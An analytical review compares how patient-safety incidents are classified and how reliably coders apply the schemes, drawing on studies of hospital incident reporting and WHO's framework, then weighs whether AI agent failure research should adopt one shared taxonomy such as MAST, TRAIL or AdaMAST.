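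In the Eindhoven model, analysts classify root causes. They draw a tree with the event at the top, keep asking why it happened, and label the causes at the bottom as technical, organisational, human, patient-related or other. These categories have 20 subcategories. The overdose might have three root causes: the nurse did not check the label (human), the two vials looked alike (technical), and the ward had no clear protocol for double-checking (organisational).

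In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009) applied the model to 522 events in Dutch hospitals and found 845 root causes, 60% of them human. Of all causes, 46% were external, meaning they arose outside the emergency department. In one case, a surgeon on duty was operating and had forgotten to pass the beeper to a colleague. That cause is external for the emergency department, but the surgeon's own department would code it as internal. Emergency department nurses wrote 85% of the reports, and the researcher interviewed nobody in other departments, which probably raised the external share.

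*Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* (Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues, 2011) applied the same model to 211 incidents found in Dutch patients' records. Only 6% of the causes were external. Another 23% were patient-related, compared with about 4% at most in the emergency departments. Some of this difference must be real, since family doctors rely less on other departments. But the emergency department study started from staff reports and this one from medical records, and using the same categories does not remove that difference in sources.

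The fourth scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), sorts contributing factors into 19 categories across four levels of an organisation. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation from Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which traces accidents to weaknesses at several such levels. Researchers have since used it in hospitals, for example in *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan*. The nurse's error would be an unsafe act, and her tiredness a precondition for it. A manager's decision to give her two shifts in a row would count as unsafe supervision, and a hospital policy of leaving posts empty would count as an organisational influence.

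### A monitoring failure under five frameworks

*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) classified a real incident under five frameworks. In January 2026, the central monitoring system in a heart intensive care unit lost its server connection twice, at about 11 am and 1 pm, and neither displayed nor stored patients' data during those periods. Staff discovered this only at 4 pm, when they tried to view the recordings. A trained user followed the restart instructions, but the screen froze and the IT department had to restart the main computer. Nobody found evidence that a patient was harmed, although the missing data made this hard to check.

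| Framework | How the incident appears | What the coding leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's patient safety classification | An information incident, detected late, with no confirmed harm but potential for severe harm | Most of the detail about how the technology failed |
| HIT-CS, for health information technology | A lost connection and a failed restart, with data loss for several patients | The degree of harm, and why the hospital had no backup |
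| SEIPS 2.0, for work systems | Problems with technology, tasks, organisation and processes, but appropriate action by staff | A main category that a hospital could count |
| Sittig and Singh's sociotechnical model | Ten entries, including missing alerts, an unresponsive screen and no backup | Which of the ten mattered most |
| HFACS, adapted for healthcare | No unsafe acts, but poor system feedback, weak oversight and limited backup | The actual or potential harm to patients |

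The frameworks also place the same fact under different headings. The late discovery falls under human information use in HIT-CS, process problems in SEIPS 2.0, lack of system monitoring in Sittig and Singh's model, and unsafe supervision in HFACS. A hospital that counted "human factors" could include the late discovery or leave it out, depending on the framework.

Jabin concludes that all five frameworks point to problems in the system rather than errors by frontline staff. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jabin applied all five alone, had helped develop HIT-CS, and worked from a report that already attributed the delay to missing alerts. Jabin's comparison table also lists the human contribution under the World Health Organization's classification as "not specified", which is not the same as finding no error. A better test would give each framework to different coders,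 with only the bare sequence of events.

### What coders agree on

Published reliability tests of medical schemes, and of HFACS in other industries, set coders very different tasks:

- Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, had three pharmacists review medication charts in two Sydney hospitals. At regular intervals, they double-checked one another's work, covering 10% of admissions.
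- Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 95 short statements of cause to 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course.
- *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) asked 101 users of an error-reporting database to rate 27 written scenarios on the NCC MERP index.
- *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008) asked five pharmacists and five physicians to use the index on 30 possible errors involving real hospital patients.
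- Smits and colleagues tested the Eindhoven model on reports from emergency, surgery and internal medicine departments.
- Gaal and colleagues had three reviewers independently read the same 50 patient records.

| Study | What coders decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | Number and type of prescribing errors (17 types) | 0.82–0.84 |
| Ergai | HFACS level of a stated cause | 0.79 |
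| | HFACS category of a stated cause | 0.67 |
| Smits and colleagues | Main category of root cause | 0.70 |
| | Subcategory of root cause | 0.63 |
| | Number of root causes | 0.45 |
| Gaal and colleagues | Whether a preventable event had occurred | 0.582 |
| | Type of event | 0.642 |
| *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme* | Severity in written scenarios, nine categories | 0.61 |
| | The same, merged into six categories | 0.74 |
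| *Reliability of the assessment* | Severity in real patients, nine categories | 0.25 |
| | Whether preventable harm had occurred | 0.36 |

In both Dutch studies, coders agreed less about what there was to classify than about how to classify it. The gap in Gaal and colleagues' study could be due to chance, because 50 records would contain only about ten incidents if they resembled the rest of the sample. The gap in Smits and colleagues' study is larger and has an obvious explanation. The number of root causes depends on when an analyst stops asking why. In the overdose example, an analyst who stops at the unchecked label finds one cause, a human one. Another who also asks about the vials and the protocol finds three causes, only one of them human. The two could agree on how to label each cause and still report very different percentages of human causes.

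Merging categories seems to improve agreement. Kappa was higher for HFACS's four levels than for its 19 categories, and higher for the NCC MERP index after its nine categories were merged into six. The index result is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.81 before merging, 0.56 to 0.90 after). Merging also discards information. The HFACS level "unsafe act", for instance, covers both honest slips and deliberate violations, which call for different responses.

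### Visible errors and hidden intentions

The kind of error Westbrook and colleagues studied probably explains much of their high scores. Before the hospitals introduced electronic prescribing, 74% of the errors were procedural, such as incomplete or illegible orders, and a pharmacist can see these on the chart. The repeated checks may have helped too. Late in the study, which lasted several years, the team also reviewed a third of all admissions again to check that standards had not drifted.

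Their results illustrate why it helps to record an error's appearance and its cause separately. On the three wards with electronic prescribing, total errors fell by 58% to 66%, entirely because procedural errors almost disappeared. Clinical errors, such as wrong doses, became more frequent on all three wards, although only one increase was statistically significant. The reviewers also recorded whether the new software contributed to each error, for example by listing an unsuitable drug next to the intended one in a menu. Excluding these software-related errors, clinical errors became less frequent at both hospitals, a decrease that a single label for each error would have hidden.

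Ergai's coders often had to guess what someone was thinking. One statement described a forklift that tipped over after its driver underestimated a container's weight. Of the 125 coders, 73% called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. The coders could not tell from the statement whether the driver misjudged the weight by eye or made a bad plan, so more training could only have made them agree by teaching them all the same guess. Kappa for decision errors was only 0.46 across the whole test.

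Two weeks later, 59 of Ergai's coders classified the statements again. On average, they chose the same category 78% of the time, while two different coders agreed 69% of the time in the first session. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from unstable judgments rather than settled differences of opinion. The coders did the second session at home or at work instead of in a classroom, which may have made them less consistent. Few studies of agent failures have had the same coders classify the same failures twice.

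### Written cases and real ones

In two tests of the NCC MERP index, kappa was 0.61 for written scenarios but only 0.25 for real patients. The clinicians in the second test also had to judge whether the drug error had caused the patient's problem, which can be hard if the patient was already seriously ill. *Reliability of the assessment* suggests that information about the patient's circumstances was difficult to interpret.

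Discussion within each profession did little to bring the two professions closer. The pharmacists reached a consensus on every case and so did the physicians, but the kappa between the two sets of agreed ratings was just 0.30. On the written scenarios, coders with a paper or computer version of the decision rules did no better than those with the index alone.

Ergai's test of HFACS was also easier than ordinary incident analysis. In a journal article of the same title, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) say they chose five statements for each of the 19 categories, whereas real incidents are not already divided into single causes that each fit a category. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), coders trained with a workbook classified 14 military air traffic incident reports. Ergai reports that the air traffic controllers in that study agreed on 36% of the categories and the human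 factors specialists on 35%, compared with 69% in Ergai's own study.

Ergai suggests that classroom training explains much of the gap. The material probably matters too. Ergai cites earlier work by Ross, Wallace and Davies, who found agreement about 10% lower when coders used actual reports instead of prepared causes. No study has varied the training and the material separately, so their effects are hard to tell apart. *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2017) reports kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 for trained coders classifying problems seen during heart operations. That is close to Ergai's figure for categories, although only three analysts took part.

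### When rejected categories count as agreement

The choice of statistic has caused a dispute about HFACS. In 2015, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three had created the system. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that the review misrepresented three studies. In those studies, overall agreement was high because coders consistently rejected codes that obviously did not apply, but agreement on the codes they used was poor.

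The studies tested a US Department of Defense version of HFACS with 147 additional subcategories. Suppose two coders each choose five of these for an accident and have none in common. They agree that the other 137 do not apply, so their agreement is 93% even though they explain the accident entirely differently. Percent agreement on MAST's 14 yes/no decisions has the same weakness, on a smaller scale.

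Shappell replied that the Defense Department had added the subcategories to HFACS, and that some of the studies had used poorly trained coders. This is a fair defence of the original scheme, but it also shows that reliability results may not carry over when an organisation adapts a taxonomy, as several agent researchers have done with MAST. According to Burnham, the US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in 2015 because the department's version was unreliable.

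### Who decides what counts as an incident?

Most of these tests used health professionals or safety specialists, who may share assumptions about what a safety problem is. In *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety*, O'Hara, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) asked 2,471 patients in English hospitals whether anything about their care had concerned them. Clinicians accepted only 406 (35%) of the 1,155 reports as patient safety incidents. The national definition covers any unintended or unexpected incident that "could have or did lead to harm".

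Whether an incident could have led to harm is a matter of judgment. The clinicians rejected a report of full bedpans left in toilets for hours but accepted one of faeces on a toilet-roll holder that were still there the next day. After three doctors agreed on how to judge 50 trial reports, they divided the remaining 553 among themselves, which left many decisions to a single doctor.

A panel of patient volunteers sorted all the reports into 14 categories of their own. Communication was the largest (22%), followed by staffing (13%) and the ward environment (12%). The researchers had asked patients about concerns in general, so clinicians were not necessarily wrong to reject most of the reports. But a hospital that classified only the 406 accepted incidents would leave out nearly two-thirds of what patients reported, and kappa would not measure that loss even if raters agreed perfectly on those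 406.

### Labels that look like explanations

Some safety researchers have a more basic objection to error categories. Sidney Dekker argued in *Illusions of Explanation* (2003) that classifying an error can amount to renaming it. To explain an action, an investigator has to show why it made sense to the person at the time, given what they knew and were trying to do. A category leaves out those circumstances. Moving the label from a nurse to her manager doesn't help, because the investigator still has to explain why the manager acted as they did.

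Brendan Wallace and Alastair Ross made a related criticism in *Beyond Human Error* (2006). Coders usually infer psychological categories, such as a lapse of memory, from the error itself, so it is circular to then give the lapse as the error's cause. Agreement among coders does not remove the circularity, since the coders may all have made the same inference.

Jabin's HFACS table, for example, lists "reduced situational awareness" among the preconditions for the monitoring failure because staff did not know the system had failed until they looked at the recordings. The label only restates that they did not know. The missing alert is a better explanation because it suggests why attentive staff could have missed the failure and what the hospital should change.

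Error categories are still useful despite this criticism. Smits and colleagues' count of external causes gave hospitals a reason to look at how emergency departments work with laboratories and surgeons, although it did not explain any particular delay. The Eindhoven method also keeps a causal tree for each event, so a reader can check the label against the account of what happened. The risk of misreading a label is greatest when nothing else is kept. For instance, someone who saw only TRAIL's label "context handling failure" for the agent that printed an overlong summary might conclude that the agent had forgotten the length limit.

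## What a common patient safety classification achieved

In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) began developing the International Classification for Patient Safety to replace medicine's competing schemes. According to Sherman, Castro and colleagues in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, existing schemes served different purposes and defined the same concept in different ways, which made it "difficult, if not impossible" to combine data from sources such as medical records, patients and coroners. They compare this to disease statistics in the 1830s, when the British statistician William Farr complained that each disease had three or four names and each name covered several diseases. In 1853 an international congress asked Farr and a colleague to prepare a common list of causes of death, which was the beginning of the International Classification of Diseases.

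### Ten classes and 48 definitions

WHO's drafting group included experts in patient safety, classification theory, health informatics, law and medicine, along with patient advocates. The group started from existing schemes, including the Eindhoven model. Some members had ties to those schemes, which gave them relevant experience but also a stake in which distinctions were kept.

A 2006 online survey about the draft drew answers from 253 specialists in its first round and from 75 of them in its second. Other experts then reviewed the framework, and native speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean checked that its concepts made sense in their languages. The reviewers found it meaningful and useful, though applying a definition to an incident is a harder test than reading it. Sherman and colleagues acknowledged that the framework needed more testing in practice.

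The result, WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), has ten classes, each for a different kind of information about an incident. The table applies them to the overdose from the previous section, changed so that the drug is morphine and the patient receives part of the wrong dose.

| Class | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Incident type | Medication: wrong dose |
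| Patient outcomes | Severe harm: slowed breathing that needed life-saving treatment |
| Patient characteristics | Age, sex and reason for being in hospital |
| Incident characteristics | Where and when it happened, and who reported it |
| Contributing factors and hazards | Two vials that look alike; a tired nurse |
| Organisational outcomes | Extra days of care |
| Detection | A monitor's alarm |
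| Mitigating factors | A colleague stops the infusion halfway |
| Ameliorating actions | Staff give an antidote and apologise |
| Actions taken to reduce risk | The ward stores the two strengths separately |

Each class branches into more specific concepts, about 600 in all. By 2009 the group had defined 48 key concepts, including near miss, no-harm incident and harmful incident. If a nurse connects the wrong blood to a patient's drip but notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident, and if the patient dies from it, it is a harmful incident. The group left out some common words because their meanings vary. "Negligence" differs between legal systems, and "accident" has a special meaning in aviation.

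Agreed definitions can still change. In the 2009 framework, "adverse event" means a harmful incident. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) limits the term to preventable harm, although its glossary credits the definition to the 2009 framework. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the second could report fewer adverse events without any change in its care.

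### Why it never became a classification

WHO said in 2009 that the scheme was "not yet a complete classification" but a conceptual framework to which national schemes could relate. It went further on its web page *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009), writing that the framework "is not a classification".

In *The ICPS*, a talk, the medical informatics researcher Schulz (2009) argued that WHO's scheme is not a strict classification, in which each subcategory is a kind of the category above it and no two categories overlap. More than a hundred of WHO's concepts appear in several places. "Healthcare professional", for instance, is listed under both the people involved in an incident and the person who reported it. Schulz concluded that the scheme was closer to a reporting form, because its headings specify what information to enter rather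 than sort incidents into kinds. He thought it could become a universal reporting standard, but doubted that incidents needed the same sort of scheme as diseases.

In WHO's patient safety classification, how a fall is recorded can depend on its outcome. WHO gives the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who falls on the way to the bathroom at night. If the patient is unharmed, the incident type is a fall. If staff find the patient unrousable the next morning, the incident type is probably "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. A hospital that counted falls by incident type alone would therefore leave out some of the worst ones. It could avoid this by also searching for falls recorded as contributing factors, but another hospital's published total might not show whether it had done so.

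WHO never finished the classification. In 2020 it said the framework had seen limited use because many reporting systems already existed when it appeared, its purposes went beyond incident reports, and few people knew about it. Sherman and colleagues had foreseen the problem of existing systems, warning that hospitals would adopt the scheme only if its benefits clearly outweighed the cost of changing their systems.

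The work did have a lasting influence. According to WHO, people who design reporting systems have found the framework an excellent starting point, and it is the basis for how the latest International Classification of Diseases, ICD-11, records patient safety events. The previous edition had no proper way to document injuries from care. Researchers in fields without a scheme have also borrowed the framework. *Patient Safety Incidents in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings*, for example, used it to design a survey because the researchers knew of no comprehensive framework for psychiatry.

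### A much smaller model

In 2011 WHO started work on a simpler standard for incident reports, the Minimal Information Model. WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide* gives two main reasons: it was hard to extract anything practical from the vast amounts of data that reporting systems collected, and many countries had not started collecting reports nationally.

The basic version has eight categories: the patient, time, location, agents involved, incident type, outcome, resulting action and the reporter's role. An "agent" here is a substance, object or system that brings about a change, such as a drug. The advanced version has ten categories because it replaces "agents involved" with separate categories for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors. Both versions also let the reporter describe the incident in free text.

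WHO first evaluated the model by analysing incident reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan. The details varied greatly with each reporting system's purpose and resources, but the broad categories were more consistent. In 2015, WHO and the European Union tested the model on 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries, and seven countries complied fully. This is encouraging, but WHO had developed the model with the European Union and several countries, so a good fit was fairly likely. Only four countries took part in a later test in other regions, and they complied with the basic version.

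Two compliant systems collect the same kinds of information but may still describe the same incident differently. Both might ask for the incident type, for example, but offer different lists to choose from. Causes are a particular problem, and WHO says the categories for them need more work.

The Common Formats, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, standardise more of the report itself. They provide set categories for reporting adverse events, near misses and unsafe conditions in different care settings (Jabin, 2026, *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*). This makes reports easier to fill in and combine. But reporting systems of this kind usually treat a software problem as a contributing factor or a device fault, even when it developed gradually through the way staff used the software.

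The Common Formats and WHO's framework overlap considerably. An "unsafe condition" in the Common Formats resembles WHO's "reportable circumstance", such as a broken defibrillator that staff took to an emergency but didn't need. In *On Building an Ontological Knowledge Base for Managing Patient Safety Events*, Liang and Gong used both schemes to build an ontology, a formal map of concepts and the relations between them. They hoped it would improve data quality and make reports easier to find.

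That ontology did not become a shared standard. Gong and two co-authors found in *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* (Wong, Gong and Ushiro, 2025) that patient safety still had no commonly agreed ontology or data structure. They describe the Minimal Information Model as only a recommendation and say that reports still differ significantly between institutions, especially in their free text. They also cite a study that found major inconsistencies in about 2,900 US reports, but don't say whether those reports used the Common Formats. They argue for building a new shared structure, so they have reason to stress what is missing, but WHO's own account is similar.

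### Three views of one hospital

The best example of what a common scheme can do is *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012). It sorted three sets of records from a Dutch teaching hospital with about 700 beds into the 13 categories of incident type, one of WHO's ten classes. The records were 736 incident reports by staff and 235 patient complaints, both from 2007, and 44 avoidable adverse events that a committee had found in the files of 744 patients who died in 2008.

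Each record could have up to three categories, which gave 1,282 labels in total. The table shows some of the more specific problems as a share of each source's labels.

| Problem | Staff reports (904 labels) | Patient complaints (327) | Reviews of deaths (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or assessment | 0.8% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Procedure or treatment | 7.7% | 20.0% | 40% |
| Rude or inappropriate behaviour | 0.3% | 22.2% | not given |
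| Waiting lists | 0% | 6.3% | not given |
| Availability of beds or services | 0.2% | 5.9% | not given |

De Feijter and colleagues also compared the overall distributions using an index that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Staff reports scored 0.32 against complaints and 0.31 against reviews of deaths, so a hospital that relied on staff reports would get a very different picture of its problems than one that relied on either of the other sources.

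The missing diagnostic errors are the most worrying gap. Judging by the percentages, all the staff reports together received only about seven labels for diagnosis, compared with about 32 for the complaints and eight for the reviews of deaths. De Feijter and colleagues suggest that doctors may see no point in reporting a wrong diagnosis once they know about it, or may not discover it until much later. The lack of reports about rudeness is easier to explain, since staff are unlikely to report their own.

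The common scheme helped. Every incident fitted at least one of the 13 categories. Two researchers first discussed 300 records until they agreed, then coded a random tenth of the rest and agreed on the main category with a kappa of 0.73. Because they had practised together, this score doesn't guarantee that another hospital would apply the categories the same way. The comparison was also within one hospital, so the researchers could have made it with a good scheme of their own, whereas WHO's scheme was meant to allow comparisons between hospitals and countries.

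The study also shows how comparing sources differs from pooling them. If the hospital had added up all the labels, diagnosis would have accounted for about 4% of them. That figure describes none of the three sources and mostly reflects the large number of staff reports. The researchers could not calculate the total number of incidents either, because the records were anonymous and the same incident might appear in more than one source.

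*Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy* later used one scheme to compare incidents that patients reported in the United Kingdom with incidents that family doctors reported in France during the COVID-19 pandemic. A difference between the two sets could come from the country or from who reported the incidents, and a common set of categories can't separate these explanations.

### Did pooling make care safer?

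WHO found little evidence that learning from incident reports had achieved major reductions in harm. At a 2016 meeting with representatives of 18 countries, participants said that examples of improvement from analysing such data were "very scarce". Many of those countries had only recently begun collecting reports, so they had had little time to benefit. But WHO is similarly cautious about richer countries, where the overall burden of harm had not fallen dramatically in a decade.

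Pooled reports have been more useful for finding problems than for solving them. The 2015 European test found that countries widely used the reports to set national safety priorities. WHO also considers large databases particularly valuable for spotting clusters of rare events. This is the strongest case for a common classification, because a hospital that sees a strange equipment failure once may not recognise it as part of a pattern.

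Finding a cluster protects patients only if hospitals then change something. Patients around the world once died from accidental potassium overdoses, and the remedy was to lock up the concentrated solution and issue it only with special authorisation. In Michigan, a set of five measures reduced bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. Recommending the same measures was not enough to repeat this success elsewhere, because hospitals also needed support from local leaders and had to overcome resistance among staff. WHO does not credit pooled incident reports for either improvement.

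Poor classification is only one possible reason for the lack of progress, and even a perfect classification would not solve the other problems. Studies cited by WHO found that reporting systems detect 7% to 15% of adverse events. Investigations are often superficial, and hospitals tend to choose weak remedies, such as more training or a new guideline. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* draws on an analysis that applied a taxonomy aligned with WHO's work to more than 60,000 incident reports, and still concludes that too much data is collected and "too little" is done with it.

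The lack of evidence also doesn't prove that pooling failed. A country that introduces a national reporting system usually can't be compared with a similar country without one, and reports may increase because staff have become more willing to report incidents. To measure the benefit, researchers would need an independent measure of harm, such as repeated reviews of patient records, and a way to separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety programmes.

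### When the categories fit badly

Researchers who tried WHO's framework in new settings sometimes had to change it. *Classification of substandard factors in perinatal care* describes a Dutch team that started from the framework and 284 examples of substandard care around birth. Many examples fitted two categories equally well. For instance, a problem with a drug could go under medication or under the doctor's management of the case. The team wanted one clear category for each problem, so they imposed a strict hierarchy, which made their scheme more consistent but less like WHO's.

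*Examining markers of safety in homecare* mapped findings about care at home to the ten classes. It placed the declining health of family caregivers under "patient outcomes", although WHO defines that class as the impact on a patient. Caregivers' declining health clearly matters to safety, but a count of patient outcomes would then combine harm to patients with harm to caregivers.

The framework's categories mostly describe incidents that have already happened, so they also fit poorly when *The patient safety practices of emergency medical teams in disaster zones* used them to sort statements about good practice. For example, the rule that a referral document must travel with the patient fell under the heading for missing or unavailable documents. The researchers shortened the heading to "Medical Records", which avoids suggesting that a document had gone missing but no longer shows what the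 rule is about.

Some of the broad categories also cover very different problems. According to *Towards safer, better healthcare*, the plan was to group problems "amenable to a common solution", but the category for clinical processes includes both a missed diagnosis and a delay caused by postponed surgery. A hospital might need better access to specialists for the first and more operating theatres for the second, so the category's total would be a poor guide to either.

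### Jabin's duplicate order

In an August 2026 Viewpoint article, Jabin argues that problems like these go beyond flaws in particular schemes. He sets out four limits of any classification when hospitals apply it to incidents involving health software.

His main example is a doctor who orders a drug through a computer system. The system accepts the same order twice because of the way the screen works and the demands of the doctor's routine. Someone notices the duplicate and corrects it before it harms the patient. Depending on the scheme, a coder might call this a medication error, a data-entry mistake, a workflow problem or a software design problem.

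| Limit | What a single label would leave out | What could be added to the record |
|---|---|---|
| It splits up interactions | The screen and the doctor's routine caused the problem together | A causal tree or a written account |
| It loses time | What happened before someone noticed the duplicate | A sequence of events with times |
| It misses spread | Other wards use the same screen | The software version and settings |
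| It makes "use error" the default explanation | The software accepted the order twice | A separate entry for the software's role |

Jabin accepts that additions like those in the third column, which are not from his own list, can improve a classification. But he argues that they only shift its limitations, because a classification must still divide a complicated process into separate units that people can compare. He presents no new data, so the claim must be judged on its reasoning and on how existing schemes behave.

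The claim is weakest for use error. In the Sydney study of electronic prescribing, reviewers recorded separately whether software had contributed to each error, which changed what the hospitals could learn from the totals. Jabin's study of the failed heart monitors also counts against the claim, since none of the five frameworks led him to blame the staff. The staff had acted appropriately, so this was not a hard test, but it suggests that a classification need not blame the user by default.

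Whether analysts can see how far a problem has spread also seems to depend on how the record is designed. If every report named the software and its settings, an analyst could find all the wards with duplicate orders and check whether they used the same screen. WHO considers large databases good at revealing such clusters. A scheme without that information would miss the connection, as Jabin says, but a hospital could add it and keep its categories.

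Losing the history of an incident is harder to avoid. WHO's framework has separate classes for the factors that precede an incident, its detection and the response, so a coder could record that someone caught the duplicate before it did harm. But the coder might not know that doctors had spent months working around an awkward screen. A longer form could ask about this, but the person who found the duplicate may not know either. In that case the evidence is missing, and a written account would lack it too.

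Jabin's argument is strongest for interactions. A coder could tick both "interface" and "workflow", but the labels wouldn't show whether the two had caused the problem together or had each been a separate minor difficulty. The Eindhoven model's causal trees preserve more of the connection. But to count incidents across hospitals, someone has to decide which trees are alike and ignore some of their differences.

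This part of the claim is true of any classification, so it is little help in judging how much harm the loss does. A label can leave out a great deal and still lead a hospital to the right remedy. Researchers could test how much the loss matters by giving one group of safety specialists the full accounts of some incidents, and other groups only the codes from different schemes, then asking each group what the hospital should fix. Jabin's view would gain support if every set of codes led to the same poor remedies, but if one scheme did nearly as well as the full accounts, the choice of scheme would matter more than he suggests.

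The main reply to Jabin is that nobody can monitor thousands of incidents without grouping them. WHO mentions a large hospital in the English Midlands that receives 30,000 reports a year, or more than 80 a day. Its safety team can't investigate each one in depth, and without categories it could not easily tell whether duplicate orders were becoming more common. Jabin agrees that classification is "indispensable" for this kind of surveillance, but he wants analysts to treat the categories as a partial view and combine them with methods that preserve the context, such as interviews or detailed accounts of how an incident developed.

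The free text in WHO's smaller model makes some of this possible. If a hospital keeps the original descriptions, its staff can search old reports for orders that the software accepted twice, whichever category the first coder chose. Language models could make such searches much faster, although Jabin points out that any new labels they assign would have the same limits as the old ones.

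## Whether agent research should adopt one shared taxonomy

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) give each agent system its own taxonomy, whereas WHO tried to bring many hospitals under one scheme. The team, which includes several of MAST's creators, argues that no list written in advance can anticipate failures in roles and subjects its writers have never seen. They tested the taxonomies produced by their method, AdaMAST, against fixed ones on the same tasks, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether agent research should share one taxonomy.

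### A taxonomy for each system

In AdaMAST, nobody writes the categories or labels the traces by hand. Language models read a sample of a system's traces and describe its subject matter and the agents' roles, while a conventional program picks out recurring signs of trouble, such as loops. The models then propose categories, called codes, merge duplicates and reject codes that the traces don't support. The codes differ from system to system, but they always fall on three axes, which correspond to where an engineer would intervene:

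- System-level codes cover failures that call for repairs to the software around the agents, such as runs that end too early.
- Role-specific codes cover failures that call for changes to one agent's role, such as a coordinator that combines conflicting answers badly.
- Domain-specific codes cover failures that call for more knowledge of the subject, such as miscounting in combinatorics problems.

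Before anyone uses the taxonomy, four language models label five new traces with it. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa is at least 0.75 for the broad area of each failure and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise the models revise the codes and try again, for up to five rounds. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that passing shows the codes can be used consistently but doesn't show they are correct. Models can also agree on an interpretation that people reject, as Beesetty found with mathematical solutions.

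### What an overlap of 0.14 means

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared the taxonomies for six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. The average across the six domains was 0.14, which is about the index of two 16-code lists that share four codes.

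The AdaMAST paper infers that a fixed checklist can't be enough, because otherwise the method would keep producing the same one. But the method makes low overlap between the lists almost inevitable, because about 72% of the codes in the six lists are role-specific or domain-specific and so are meant to fit one kind of system. Even if the system-level codes overlapped as much as the lengths of the lists allow, the average overlap would be only about 0.14 with no matches among the other codes.

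For system-level codes alone, the average overlap was 0.47. It ranged from 0 between competitive programming and reading comprehension to 1 between science questions and the marketplace, two systems with little else in common. Some of this agreement may come from the language model, which suggests likely system-level failures before it looks for evidence of them.

The index also depends on what counts as the same code. The published lists for mathematics and reading comprehension have four system-level codes each, but the index reported for that pair is 0.50, which is impossible for two lists of four. The comparison must have used other versions of the lists or grouped some codes first.

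Taxonomies can also use different names for the same failures. AdaMAST generated 29 codes from the traces in TRAIL, the dataset of labelled errors by Deshpande and colleagues. A language model matched 28 of the 29 to a TRAIL category, often several codes to one category. For instance, misreading an image and extracting the wrong piece of text both matched TRAIL's category for misinterpreted tool output. Most of the new codes therefore seem to subdivide failures that TRAIL already covered, although the MAST mappings showed that a match between categories may not hold for individual failures.

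### Agreement with TRAIL's experts

Four language models labelled 117 TRAIL traces, once with TRAIL's own categories and once with the AdaMAST codes. Their agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. The higher agreement with AdaMAST's codes is surprising, because the experts had used TRAIL's categories.

However, these kappas measure agreement only on three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. For TRAIL's twenty individual categories, agreement with the experts was about 0.34, too low to support comparisons of how common each failure is. The 0.682 figure also comes from accepting a label if any of the four models chose it. When at least two models had to choose it, kappa fell to 0.500.

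TRAIL's lower score may partly reflect the overlap between its categories that Madvil and colleagues described. In their example, a skipped search has both a planning label and a reasoning label, so a model that chose only one would disagree with the experts about a broad area even if it identified the failure correctly. The result is therefore good evidence that TRAIL's categories could be improved, but weaker evidence that every system needs its own categories.

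### Useful for repair, useful for science

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues also tested whether the taxonomies improve agents. In two tests, a coding agent paused at checkpoints to look for failures in its own recent work. In a third, a program repeatedly rewrote a multi-agent system for olympiad problems, using feedback on the system's failures, and the team tested the best design on 655 new problems.

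| Feedback | SWE-agent with GPT-5 (50 attempts) | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 (150 attempts) | Olympiad problems (655) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64.0% | 84.6% (original design) |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | not tested | 87.9% |
| MAST | 68% | 67.3% | 89.5% |
| AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% | 91.9% |

AdaMAST came first in every column, but its lead over MAST was one task in the first test and five attempts in the second, which could easily be chance. Its lead on olympiad problems was larger, at about 16, but each figure comes from a single search, and a second search might have found a different design. MAST's results also lend some support to shared taxonomies, because it was designed for multi-agent systems yet helped single coding agents nearly as much as a custom list did.

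Other tests suggest that the exact categories matter less than the information that comes with them. In a search on mathematics problems, the average score was 61.1% with a prose summary of the failures and 56.7% with the codes, a difference within the variation between runs. In another test, a judge chose the best of five attempts at each command-line task. For all three agents, a taxonomy generated for olympiad problems worked at least as well as the one generated for these tasks. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues explain that the judge relied heavily on general features of the traces, and they present the codes as a reusable vocabulary, not as a better format for feedback.

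A taxonomy can also help engineers repair one system without helping researchers compare several. During the olympiad search, AdaMAST revised its codes three times, and 12 of the 28 codes from the middle of the search had stopped appearing by the end. An engineer would want this, but it makes failure counts from early and late in the search hard to compare.

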